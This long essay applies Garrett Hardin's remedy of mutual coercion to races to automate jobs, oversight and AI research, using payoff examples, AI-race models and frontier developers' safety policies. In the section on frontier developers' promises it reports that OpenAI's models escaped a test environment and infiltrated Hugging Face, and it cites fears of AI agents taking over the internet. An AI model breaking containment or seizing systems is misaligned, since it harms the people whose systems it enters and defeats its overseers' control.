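# Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon, as a remedy for races to automate

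## Hardin's phrase and the race to automate

"Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" is the remedy that the American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1915–2003) proposed for cases in which people ruin something they all depend on by each acting sensibly in their own interest. The remedy is a rule backed by penalties that binds everyone who agreed to it, including those who later want to break it. Hardin applied it to human population growth in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay in the journal *Science* that teachers of ecology, economics, law and philosophy have assigned ever since.

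The same reasoning now comes up in arguments about AI. In a race to automate, each actor replaces human work or human decisions with AI because its rivals do or may. A company may replace its staff this way, a laboratory may hand over its research, and an army may hand over its choice of targets. All the competitors might prefer that nobody had started. If so, Hardin's remedy is a natural one to consider, and it raises the questions of who would have to agree to a rule that binds everyone and who could enforce it.

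### The herdsman's reckoning

Hardin began with the nuclear arms race, as an example of a problem that better technology cannot solve. He then turned to a pasture open to all, an example from William Forster Lloyd, who lectured on it at Oxford in 1833. Each herdsman asks what one more animal would be worth to him. He keeps all the proceeds when he sells it, a gain that Hardin scored as nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that other animals needed, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so the owner's share is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

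Taken literally, +1 and −1 would cancel out for the herdsmen as a group. The tragedy requires a pasture so full that another animal does more damage than it earns. Suppose twenty herdsmen share such a pasture. Another cow earns its owner $100 and costs the twenty of them $300 in thinner animals, or $15 each, so the owner gains $85. If all twenty add a cow, each earns $100 but loses 20 × $15 = $300, ending up $200 worse off than if nobody had.

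Economists call the $285 that falls on the other nineteen an externality, an effect on other people that the person acting has no private reason to count. Hardin's essay gives another example, a factory owner on the bank of a stream who thinks he has a natural right to muddy the water flowing past.

Adding the cow is also a dominant strategy, an option that serves an actor best whatever the others do. The herdsman ends up $85 better off by adding a cow than by abstaining, whether the other nineteen all hold back or all add one. Warning the herdsmen therefore does little good, because each can see the ruin coming but knows that his own restraint would not prevent it.

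### Conscience and coercion

Hardin had two objections to simply asking people to hold back. The first was that the appeal selects against those who heed it. If society asks couples to have fewer children for the common good, those who comply leave fewer descendants than those who ignore the request. If a sense of duty passes from parents to children, by genes or by upbringing, people who respond to the appeal gradually become rarer. The second objection was psychological. Someone who refuses faces open blame as a bad citizen, but someone who complies suspects that everyone else privately thinks him a simpleton for standing aside while they help themselves.

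The selection argument is weak for human families, at least over the periods governments plan for. It fits companies better, because a company that turns down a saving its rivals accept can lose its customers within a few years, and this doesn't depend on heredity.

Free riders gain from others' restraint without restraining themselves. The standard example is a driver who evades taxes but uses public roads. Hardin also used taxes as an example, arguing that people accept compulsory taxes, even if they don't enjoy paying them, because they recognize that voluntary ones would favor those without a conscience.

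In this argument, coercion means penalizing a choice so that people choose differently. Hardin wanted the word to cover mild cases. For example, a city that wants shoppers to share parking spaces can use meters and fines to make long stays increasingly expensive without forbidding them. Hardin admitted that an advertising man might call this persuasion, but he preferred "coercion" because it was more candid.

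Bank robbery is the harsher case. The robber treats the bank as if it were a commons, and nobody proposes to stop him with a talk about responsibility and nothing else. Looking back three decades later, Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, explained where the mutuality comes in. Hardin might like to rob banks, but was unwilling to let other citizens do it, and so most people join in passing laws that tie their own hands along with everyone else's. (Thomas Hobbes had defended the power of the state along similar lines three centuries before.)

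Hardin's phrase also sets a condition, since the only coercion he recommended was coercion "mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". This condition is meant to provide legitimacy, which is the right of a rule or an enforcer to bind people, as distinct from the power to do so. A parking officer and a gangster may both be able to make a driver hand over twenty dollars, but only the officer has a right to the money.

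But a majority's agreement will still bind some people who never accepted the rule. Hardin said little about what the majority owes them, or about how to decide who counts as affected. Hardin thought inherited property was unjust but better than a commons, and wrote, "Injustice is preferable to total ruin," but people who lose the vote may want a fuller justification.

### What the essay was for

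The text began as an address to a scientific meeting in Utah. Hardin recalled scribbling in the phrase on the way there, after six full revisions and a last reading to family and friends.

Population was part of Hardin's argument from the beginning. He thought that parents enjoy the rewards of having children while the whole population bears much of the cost, and that a welfare state makes this worse by sparing parents the consequences of having more children than they can feed. He concluded that society would have to give up the freedom to breed. Some thirty governments had endorsed the principle in 1967 that decisions about family size belong to the family, and Hardin explicitly rejected it.

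Critics objected that this, unlike parking meters, would give the state power over people's bodies. India later used such power in its sterilization drive of the mid-1970s, as did China in its one-child policy. Hardin's forecast has not held up well either. Women worldwide had an average of about five children in 1968 and have fewer than two and a half now, and most countries where births fell did not use coercion.

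Hardin's later politics have drawn harsher criticism. "Lifeboat Ethics", a 1974 essay, argued against sending food aid to poor countries and against admitting immigrants from them. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organization that tracks extremists, lists Hardin as a white nationalist. In the 1998 essay, Hardin still attributed every necessary limit on freedom to population growth, and complained that any attempt to restrict it met with cries of elitism, despotism and fascism.

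Hardin's argument about the herdsman does not depend on any of these views. But he was sure that only coercion could solve the problem of births, and most countries solved it without coercion. That seems a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting that automation is a problem only coercion can solve.

Hardin conceded one point to critics, who had shown that the users of many real pastures and fisheries set rules for one another (Elinor Ostrom's studies are the best known), and that Hardin had confused a shared resource with one that has no rules for its use. Hardin later called the omission of the word "unmanaged" the "weightiest mistake" in the paper. In the corrected view, a managed commons may succeed or fail, whether the management is socialist or private, but an unmanaged commons, where people feel free to help themselves, ends in ruin.

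Hardin had made this concession before 1998. According to *Uncommon Tragedy*, an article on a socialist party's website, he said in *New Scientist* in October 1988 that the title should have included the word "unmanaged". With that qualification, whether his argument applies to automation depends largely on whether laws, customs or customers already limit how far companies can automate. An industry with such limits differs from the open pasture he described in 1968.

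### Three levels of the race

People usually have jobs in mind when they talk about a race to automate. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28% of the cuts to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Employers citing AI now include insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030 as it automates its supply chain (Morningstar, *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push*, 2026).

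These figures need some care because employers choose what to blame for a layoff, and the total for the first eleven months of 2026 was 41% below that for the same months of 2025. So far, the race to automate is mostly something people expect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

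A layoff is also weak evidence about rivals. Procter & Gamble's stated aim is to lower its costs, which it might want to do even without competitors. The connection between one company's layoffs and another's losses has to come from theory. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, but the laid-off workers then spend less, and that loss is spread over every firm in the industry, so the firm bears only a fraction of it. Its incentive is the same as the herdsman's, with customers in place of grass. In the model, automating beyond the level that maximizes the firms' joint profits is a dominant strategy. The result depends on the assumption that displaced workers do not soon recover their lost income, which may not hold.

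Companies can also keep their staff but take them out of the decisions. This removes human oversight, meaning people's practical ability to understand, approve, correct and stop what an AI system does. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who approves a shortlist of candidates after an AI system has ranked and filtered them. The recruiter still makes the final choice, but has much less control over how that choice came about.

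*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November on a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. More than half said that the AI their teams use can act within set rules without routine review, or can finish whole processes without human approval. Organizations can't always check what the AI did afterwards, either. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organizations let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit everything the agents do.

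In the November survey, 87% said that AI projects need faster authorization if the company is to stay competitive, which is at least some sign of pressure from rivals. Of that same group, 91% said that their company needs to approve, monitor and control AI more effectively. Those managers sound a little like herdsmen who can see that the pasture is being overgrazed. This evidence is only suggestive, because faster approval need not be worse approval, and managers describing their own teams may not know exactly what AI is running.

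There is also evidence of companies pulling back. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reported on firms that use autonomous agents. The share that said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A decline that large in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer. But if the decline is real, removing human approval does not look like a dominant strategy, probably because a company whose agent breaks its own systems pays for most of the damage itself. That gives the company its own motive to keep human approval, so the case for a general rule is weaker there than where the harm falls on customers, job applicants or the public.

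A race to automate AI research could spread the harm furthest. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models). In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). By OpenAI's definition, the intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

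People still set the tasks. Unlike a supply chain, this work produces the next AI system, and an uncaught mistake can carry over into whatever people build with that system. The day before the announcement, OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misalignment, in which an AI system acted against its developers' intentions.

OpenAI said that automated research, done responsibly, would produce models that improve human welfare. It did not cite its rivals as a reason to automate. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced both targets, with dates, on a public livestream in October 2025, and every other frontier developer has since had to plan for the possibility that OpenAI will meet them.

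## When a race to automate is a trap

A race to automate is a trap only if each actor does best by automating, no matter what the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if none had automated. If two bakeries each buy a faster oven because the other might, they are in ordinary competition, and both may come out ahead. Hardin designed his remedy for traps, and it makes much less sense in other races.

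### The condition

Suppose that in an industry of n firms, people review what the AI does before it takes effect. A firm that drops the review saves time and money worth g. Each time a firm does so, every firm, including that one, loses c. The loss might come from customers who trust the whole industry less after an accident, or from a security hole that one firm's unchecked software opens in systems all the firms use.

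A firm that drops the review gains g and bears its own share of the loss, c, so its position changes by g − c. The other firms' choices don't affect that difference, because they reduce its payoff by the same amount whether or not it keeps its reviewers. So if g > c, dropping the review is a dominant strategy. If all n firms drop it, each ends up with g − nc, compared with zero if all had kept it. They are worse off only if g < nc, so a trap requires c < g < nc.

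With ten firms, g = 3 and c = 1 (in millions of dollars a year, say), the condition holds, because 3 lies between 1 and 10. A firm that drops the review alone gains 3 − 1 = 2, while the other nine lose 1 each. If all ten drop it, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. A firm that then brings its reviewers back gives up 3 and avoids a loss of only 1, which takes it from −7 to −9, so it can sincerely regret the race and still have reason to stay in it.

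If the gain is 12 instead, the firms are no longer in a trap. Each still drops the review, but once all ten have done so, each is 12 − 10 = 2 better off than at the start. They have no reason to bind one another, so they would reject Hardin's bargain if a regulator offered it. A rule might still be justified if dropping the review harms customers, job applicants or the public, whose losses are not included in g or c. But the case for the rule would then rest entirely on that harm, and the coercion would not be mutual.

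The simple version also assumes that a firm gains the same amount by dropping the review however many rivals have dropped it, which often won't be true. Suppose a firm gains only 0.5 if it stops reviewing while the other nine carry on, because customers avoid it, but gains 3 once the others have all stopped. If the others keep their reviewers, a firm that drops its own ends up at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it keeps them too. If the others have stopped, it stops. This is an assurance problem, in which each firm would keep its reviewers if it were sure the others would keep theirs. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

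| Gain from dropping the review (n = 10, c = 1) | Result for a firm that drops it alone | Result for each firm if all drop it | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −9.5 | No firm wants to drop it |
| 3 | +2 | −7 | Trap |
| 12 | +11 | +2 | All the firms gain by racing |
| 0.5 if the others keep it, 3 if they have dropped it | −0.5 | −7 | Assurance problem |

An assurance problem and a trap can look the same from outside, since in both the firms may all be racing and regretting it, but they need different remedies. Firms with an assurance problem need believable information about one another, so an inspector who only publishes findings may be enough. In a trap, that information doesn't help, because a firm that learns the other nine are keeping their promise still gains 2 by breaking its own.

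However, a binding agreement can be worth signing even if some firms stay out. In the ten-firm trap, a firm that joins gives up 3 but avoids a loss of 1 for each member that holds back, including itself. Four members are therefore enough to leave each of them better off than if all ten raced. With four holding back and six racing, each of the four ends up at −6 instead of −7. The six free riders do better still, at −3. The four may well resent being the only ones to hold back, but a refusal by one or two rivals is not in itself a reason to abandon the agreement.

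### Layoffs, precipices and lost influence

Nobody can look up g and c for a real industry, so economists and AI researchers have built models that derive the gains and losses from assumptions.

*The AI Layoff Trap* has much the same structure as the ten-firm example, where g is the saving on wages and the shared loss is the laid-off workers' lost spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assumed that the firms foresee all of this, and found that they still automate too much. Better AI makes the excess worse. So does more competition, because each firm then bears a smaller fraction of the demand it destroys. A monopolist would bear all of it, and so would not have this reason to automate too much.

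The paper also rejects several plausible remedies. A universal basic income supports demand, but a firm deciding whether to replace one more worker still weighs the same saving against the same small loss of sales. Taxing capital income, retraining workers or giving them shares in the company doesn't correct this comparison either. Bargaining among the firms fails because automating is each firm's dominant strategy, so each would gain by leaving any deal. Only a tax on automation itself removes the excess automation in the model.

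These results hold only if displaced workers' spending stays lost and those workers are the industry's customers. An insurer's former staff buy very little of its insurance. If only insurers automate, other industries lose most of the spending, and the loss to insurers may be too small to trap them. The argument is more plausible when a whole economy automates at once, because far more firms share the damage and each firm's layoffs hurt all the others.

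*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as disaster.

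Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.3. To overtake, the other must choose a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If enmity is 1, the trailing team has nothing to lose and will do this whenever it can cut its safety far enough. The leader can prevent it only by reducing its own safety to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the trailing team values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own. It will let a leader with a safety level of 0.6 win, because that is worth as much to it as winning with a safety level of 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 40%.

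With enmity at 0.5, both teams would prefer that both be completely safe. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.6, and the trailing team 0.5 instead of 0.3. But they would need a penalty, not just trust, to keep them there, because the trailing team could beat a completely safe leader with a safety level just under 0.7, which is worth more to it than 0.5. With enmity at 1, the trailing team would have no reason to agree even to a penalty, because it gets nothing from an agreement that lets its rival win.

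The paper's most surprising result is that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This weakens the hope that openness will calm a race, although knowing how careful a rival is could have a different effect. The paper's model is now mainly of historical interest because it has a single finish line and a single winner, whereas several companies have been near the front for years, releasing one AI model after another.

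*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without anyone intending it, and may not notice for some time. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies respond to people partly because they need workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a practical reason to care what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Losses in one area can also spread to others, for example if companies that no longer need many employees use their wealth to influence governments.

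Each decision to automate then does a tiny amount of harm to a very large number of people. This can create a trap, because almost any private saving exceeds the decision-maker's own share of the harm. It is much harder to say whether the total harm exceeds the total saving, because the argument is qualitative and people might respond to a loss of influence by voting for protections while their votes still count. Still, the argument identifies a harm that companies would leave out of their calculations even if they tried to be thorough.

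### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers have put some of their reasoning about one another in writing. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for AI that could cause severe harm, the company may relax the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that relaxing its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented this provision as a way to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

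OpenAI's stated reason for the clause was that its safeguards prevent less harm once a rival's unprotected system is available, because people who want to do harm can use that system instead. This is different from commercial pressure, which a reader might naturally infer from the clause. In terms of the ten-firm example, the damage from dropping a safeguard shrinks as more firms drop theirs. That makes the situation more like an assurance problem, because holding back is worth more when others do it too. The clause also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards only after a rival has released a system without them, whereas a firm in a strict trap would want to go first. At worst, OpenAI's safeguards could fall most of the way to the level of the least careful developer's.

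*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the earlier Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, set out levels of capability and the protections each would require to keep risk acceptable, along with a commitment to pause. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

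In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic attributes its change in policy to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is close to a textbook description of a trap. But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of a trap that it expected.

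Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the revision besides competition. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewriting recalled pushing for the change for about a year, and believed that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. A company might want to fix these problems even if it had no competitors.

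Anthropic also said that it might be impossible to meet the old policy's highest requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organization, on a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considered the standard "currently not possible" and thought that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company in a trap is able to hold back but does better by racing. Anthropic's obstacle here is different, because willingness alone would not enable it to meet the standard. The company had already introduced its existing safeguards by itself, at what it called reasonable cost, so it had evidently not been in a trap at that level.

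The new policy still includes some commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model (roughly, one that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress) and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

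A firm in a strict trap would never make Anthropic's promise about careful competitors, because it would race against careful rivals as readily as against careless ones. If Anthropic means what it says, it has something closer to an assurance problem. But the promise requires evidence about all the relevant competitors, so a single secretive laboratory could be enough to suspend it, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. If it is level with careless rivals, it has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause.

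OpenAI has gone further in practice. During testing in 2026, its AI models broke out of a closed environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports that the company slowed down in response to that incident and to early signs that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, without giving a date for resuming. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

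OpenAI did not make any of this conditional on what its competitors did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that racing is a dominant strategy for a frontier developer. This is probably because much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI, whose models had just broken into another company's systems. But a company that can pause for two weeks after an embarrassing incident may still be unable to slow down for a year.

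### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that they asked the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They may have appealed to the government because they were caught in a trap, or because their bosses had already refused their request.

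Amodei runs an AI company, and in September he himself made the case for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make AI safer.

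Amodei's plan separates what a company can do alone from what it can't. Anthropic committed immediately to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Limits on the speed of progress would need the agreement of the other companies in democratic countries, with government help, and the last step would need agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This fits the trap condition, since a company can adopt restraints alone when they barely weaken its competitive position, but wants others to join it when they would weaken it a lot.

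Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." If all three mean it, the leaders of three rival companies prefer a general slowdown to a general race, which is one of the two conditions for a trap. The other is that each would race even if the others slowed down, and they said little about that.

Amodei believes that competition can also push companies toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described how Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices had attracted them. Those companies, he wrote, almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, a company that abandons a safeguard saves money but loses some talent, so it gains less than it seems to. But Amodei conceded that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also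 speeds up the whole field. He did not think this was enough, and the essay also outlines legislation.

All these statements are easy to make, because a chief executive who calls for a slowdown he doubts will happen gets credit for responsibility and gives up nothing. The February revision had already made some observers cynical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded AI companies' safety promises were worthless.

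The first big agreement after Amodei's essay did little to reassure them. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could be useful if the companies have an assurance problem, where each mainly needs to know what the others are doing. If they are in a trap, a voluntary accord leaves every signatory with the same reason to cheat as before. Anthropic's evaluators are better evidence of sincerity, because they are a real inconvenience and have already started work, but hosting them is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

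Some of the racers may also expect to win. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to go public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position might like a slowdown that keeps everyone where they are. Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to leaving the industry to police itself. President Trump, by contrast, opposed a slowdown when asked about one in September, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins".

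If the prize is big enough, racing is worth the damage, as in the example where the gain was 12. But firms may overestimate their chances of winning. Suppose that dropping the review gives each of the ten firms a chance at a single prize worth 24, and that each puts its own chance at one half. Each then values the gain at 12 and sees no trap. But if all ten race, their chances can't add up to more than one, so the average firm's chance is at most a tenth and its gain is worth at most 2.4. Since 2.4 lies between 1 and 10, the firms are in a trap without knowing it, and all ten would oppose a rule that would make the average firm better off.

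It is still unclear whether rivals are automating fast enough to force a company to do the same. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads only as fast as people and organizations change how they work, which is much slower than the technology improves. The survey of nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity, fits that view. A company loses few customers to a rival that AI has not yet made more productive, so it can afford to keep its reviewers while that lasts.

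Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that races to deploy AI carelessly would differ from one industry to another. Self-driving cars are an encouraging case. Uber gave up its program after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, General Motors closed its Cruise robotaxi service after another serious accident, and the more cautious Waymo kept growing. It was clear whose car had done the damage, so the company responsible bore the consequences. Social media turned out worse. TikTok's success pushed its competitors toward feeds chosen by algorithms, and any harm to users or to politics was too diffuse for anyone to hold one company responsible.

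Slow adoption is least reassuring in AI research, because a frontier developer is its own customer. It doesn't have to wait for a cautious buyer to reorganize, and can use a new model to work on the next one as soon as the model is good enough. If Amodei is right about what has happened since the summer of 2026, the handful of companies that build AI are already under much more pressure to keep up than the thousands that buy it.

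## Why a rule that forces everyone can be justified to each

A company that drops its human reviewers only because its rivals have dropped theirs might welcome a law against dropping them, even though nobody is stopping it from keeping its reviewers now. Philosophers and economists have been explaining since the seventeenth century why people might want such laws, and one of the clearest examples comes from ice hockey.

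### Helmets and working hours

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), begins with what hockey players told *Newsweek* after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in 1969. Many thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. Some believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared that opponents would laugh at them. Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, vowed to wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he still didn't. Another player said, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them."

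According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote on one in secret. That is better evidence than an interview, because nobody can laugh at a player for a secret vote.

Schelling also pointed out that a rule can change what an action means. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks that of a baseball player who puts on the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, shareholders may ask why a company still pays people to check work that its competitors leave unchecked. If the law requires the checking, managers can simply answer that they have to do it.

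John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, had described a similar problem in 1848, with factory hours in place of helmets. He supposed that workers who put in ten hours a day could all cut back to nine and still earn the same daily wage, or nearly the same. If that wage is $100, a worker who leaves after nine hours while the others stay for ten gets $90, if the factory keeps him on. If the others have all moved to nine hours for $100, an hour's work pays about $11, so a worker who stays for a tenth hour earns $111. Each worker earns more by staying the extra hour in both cases, so they all work ten hours for $100 when they could have earned the same for nine.

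Mill argued that a legal limit on hours would not overrule the workers' judgment about their own interests. It would carry out that judgment, which they couldn't do one by one. This makes it different from a law that protects people from their own folly, such as one that forbids swimming in a dangerous river. Mill would have preferred a custom of short hours that left anyone free to work longer. He feared, though, that so many would take the extra money that the others would soon have to follow. (He was making a point about the role of law, and did not recommend a nine-hour limit in the circumstances of the time.)

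He thought that laws against robbery had the same basis, as Hardin would more than a century later.

### Hobbes's war and Hume's meadow

Thomas Hobbes, writing in the aftermath of the English Civil War, gave a much bleaker version of the argument. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagined people living without government, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. They fight for gain, for reputation, and out of distrust of one another.

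Distrust matters most for a race to automate. Hobbes thought that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their own safety requires. Others would gladly live "within modest bounds", but if they only defended themselves, they would eventually fall to someone who had been expanding, so they have to expand too. If Hobbes was right, a few people who want a race can force everyone to join it, even if most would rather not.

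Hobbes called this condition war because people in it are disposed to fight, even when they aren't fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days, not just a shower or two. Without assurance of peace, people don't farm or build, because someone else may take what they produce. Hobbes admitted that there had probably never been such a war across the whole world, but he asked doubters why they lock their doors at night, even in a country with laws and armed officers.

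Hobbes offers a solution in the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*. Each person should give up the right to do whatever he likes, provided that others do the same, and should be content with as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. The condition matters because a person who gives up this right alone makes himself prey to others, and nobody has a duty to do that. Some of Anthropic's commitments have roughly this form, since they are conditional on its competitors' precautions.

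Whoever disarms first has only the others' word that they will follow. Hobbes, who wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", thought that any reasonable suspicion makes such a promise void unless a common power can force both sides to keep it.

David Hume was more optimistic about small groups. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that two neighbors who share a meadow can agree to drain it without anyone forcing them, because each can easily tell what the other has in mind and knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbors could hardly manage it, because they would struggle to settle on a plan and each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Hume thought this was why people need governments to build bridges and harbors.

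The thousands of companies that buy AI are like Hume's thousand neighbors. The handful of frontier developers are closer to his two neighbors, so promises among them are more plausible. But each of the two neighbors can see whether the other is digging the ditch, while a developer can't see into a rival's data center and may keep its side of a bargain long after the rival has stopped.

### The argument in five premises

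The hockey players, the factory workers and Hobbes's frightened neighbors all have the same kind of reason to accept a binding rule. It rests on five premises:

1. Each party would rather that everyone held back than that everyone raced.
2. No party can bring this about by holding back alone.
3. Promises are not enough, because each party would gain by breaking its own.
4. The penalty for breaking the rule is no heavier than it needs to be.
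5. The rule binds every party on the same terms.

If all five are true, each party's own preferences give it a reason to accept the rule, so nobody has to tell a company that human oversight is good for it.

The shared preference for restraint makes the coercion mutual. A company that expects to win the race doesn't have this preference, and neither does one whose founders believe that the sooner AI replaces human work, the better for humanity. A government that restrained such a company to protect the public couldn't truthfully say that the company wanted the rule.

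The second premise explains why a party that wants restraint doesn't simply practice it. The premise does not hold where a company can protect itself by acting alone, as a bank can by checking the transfers its own AI system makes.

A group can sometimes achieve what no single party could, even if others don't join. Schelling contrasted a lighthouse with a limit on whaling. If enough shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, it is worth the expense to each of them, however many other ships use its light for free. But whalers who limit their catch may gain nothing if too many others keep hunting without limit, because the whales disappear anyway.

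Some AI safety measures are like the lighthouse. Three companies could pay for a shared laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous flaws, and benefit from it even if a fourth refused to contribute. A limit on automated AI research might be more like the limit on whaling. If one careless developer outside the agreement could cause the catastrophe that the others fear, their restraint might do little to prevent it.

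The case for force depends on the premise about promises. If that premise is false, the parties have at most an assurance problem, which they can solve without fines.

Penalties also need a limit. Hobbes argued that a punishment must outweigh what an offender hopes to gain by the offense. But he wrote that punishment should aim only at future good, by correcting the offender or guiding others, and he called punishment with any other aim cruelty.

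Inspectors' mistakes are also a practical reason to keep fines moderate. In the ten-firm trap, a firm gains $2 million a year by cheating while the others comply, and loses $7 million a year if everyone races. Suppose that inspectors catch half of the firms that cheat, but also wrongly fine one honest firm in ten. Cheating then raises a firm's chance of a fine from 10% to 50%. A fine of $6 million is enough to deter cheating, because it adds an average of 0.4 × 6 = $2.4 million a year to a cheating firm's fines, which is more than the $2 million it gains. Mistaken fines cost an honest firm an average of 0.1 × 6 = $0.6 million a year, so it is still $6.4 million a year better off than in the race. A fine of $100 million would also deter cheating, but mistaken fines would then cost an honest firm an average of $10 million a year, and it would be better off racing.

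Equal terms matter because parties won't agree without them. Hobbes argued that even if some people are superior by nature, the others don't believe it and won't make peace as inferiors. He added that nobody should keep a right for himself that he wouldn't allow to everyone else.

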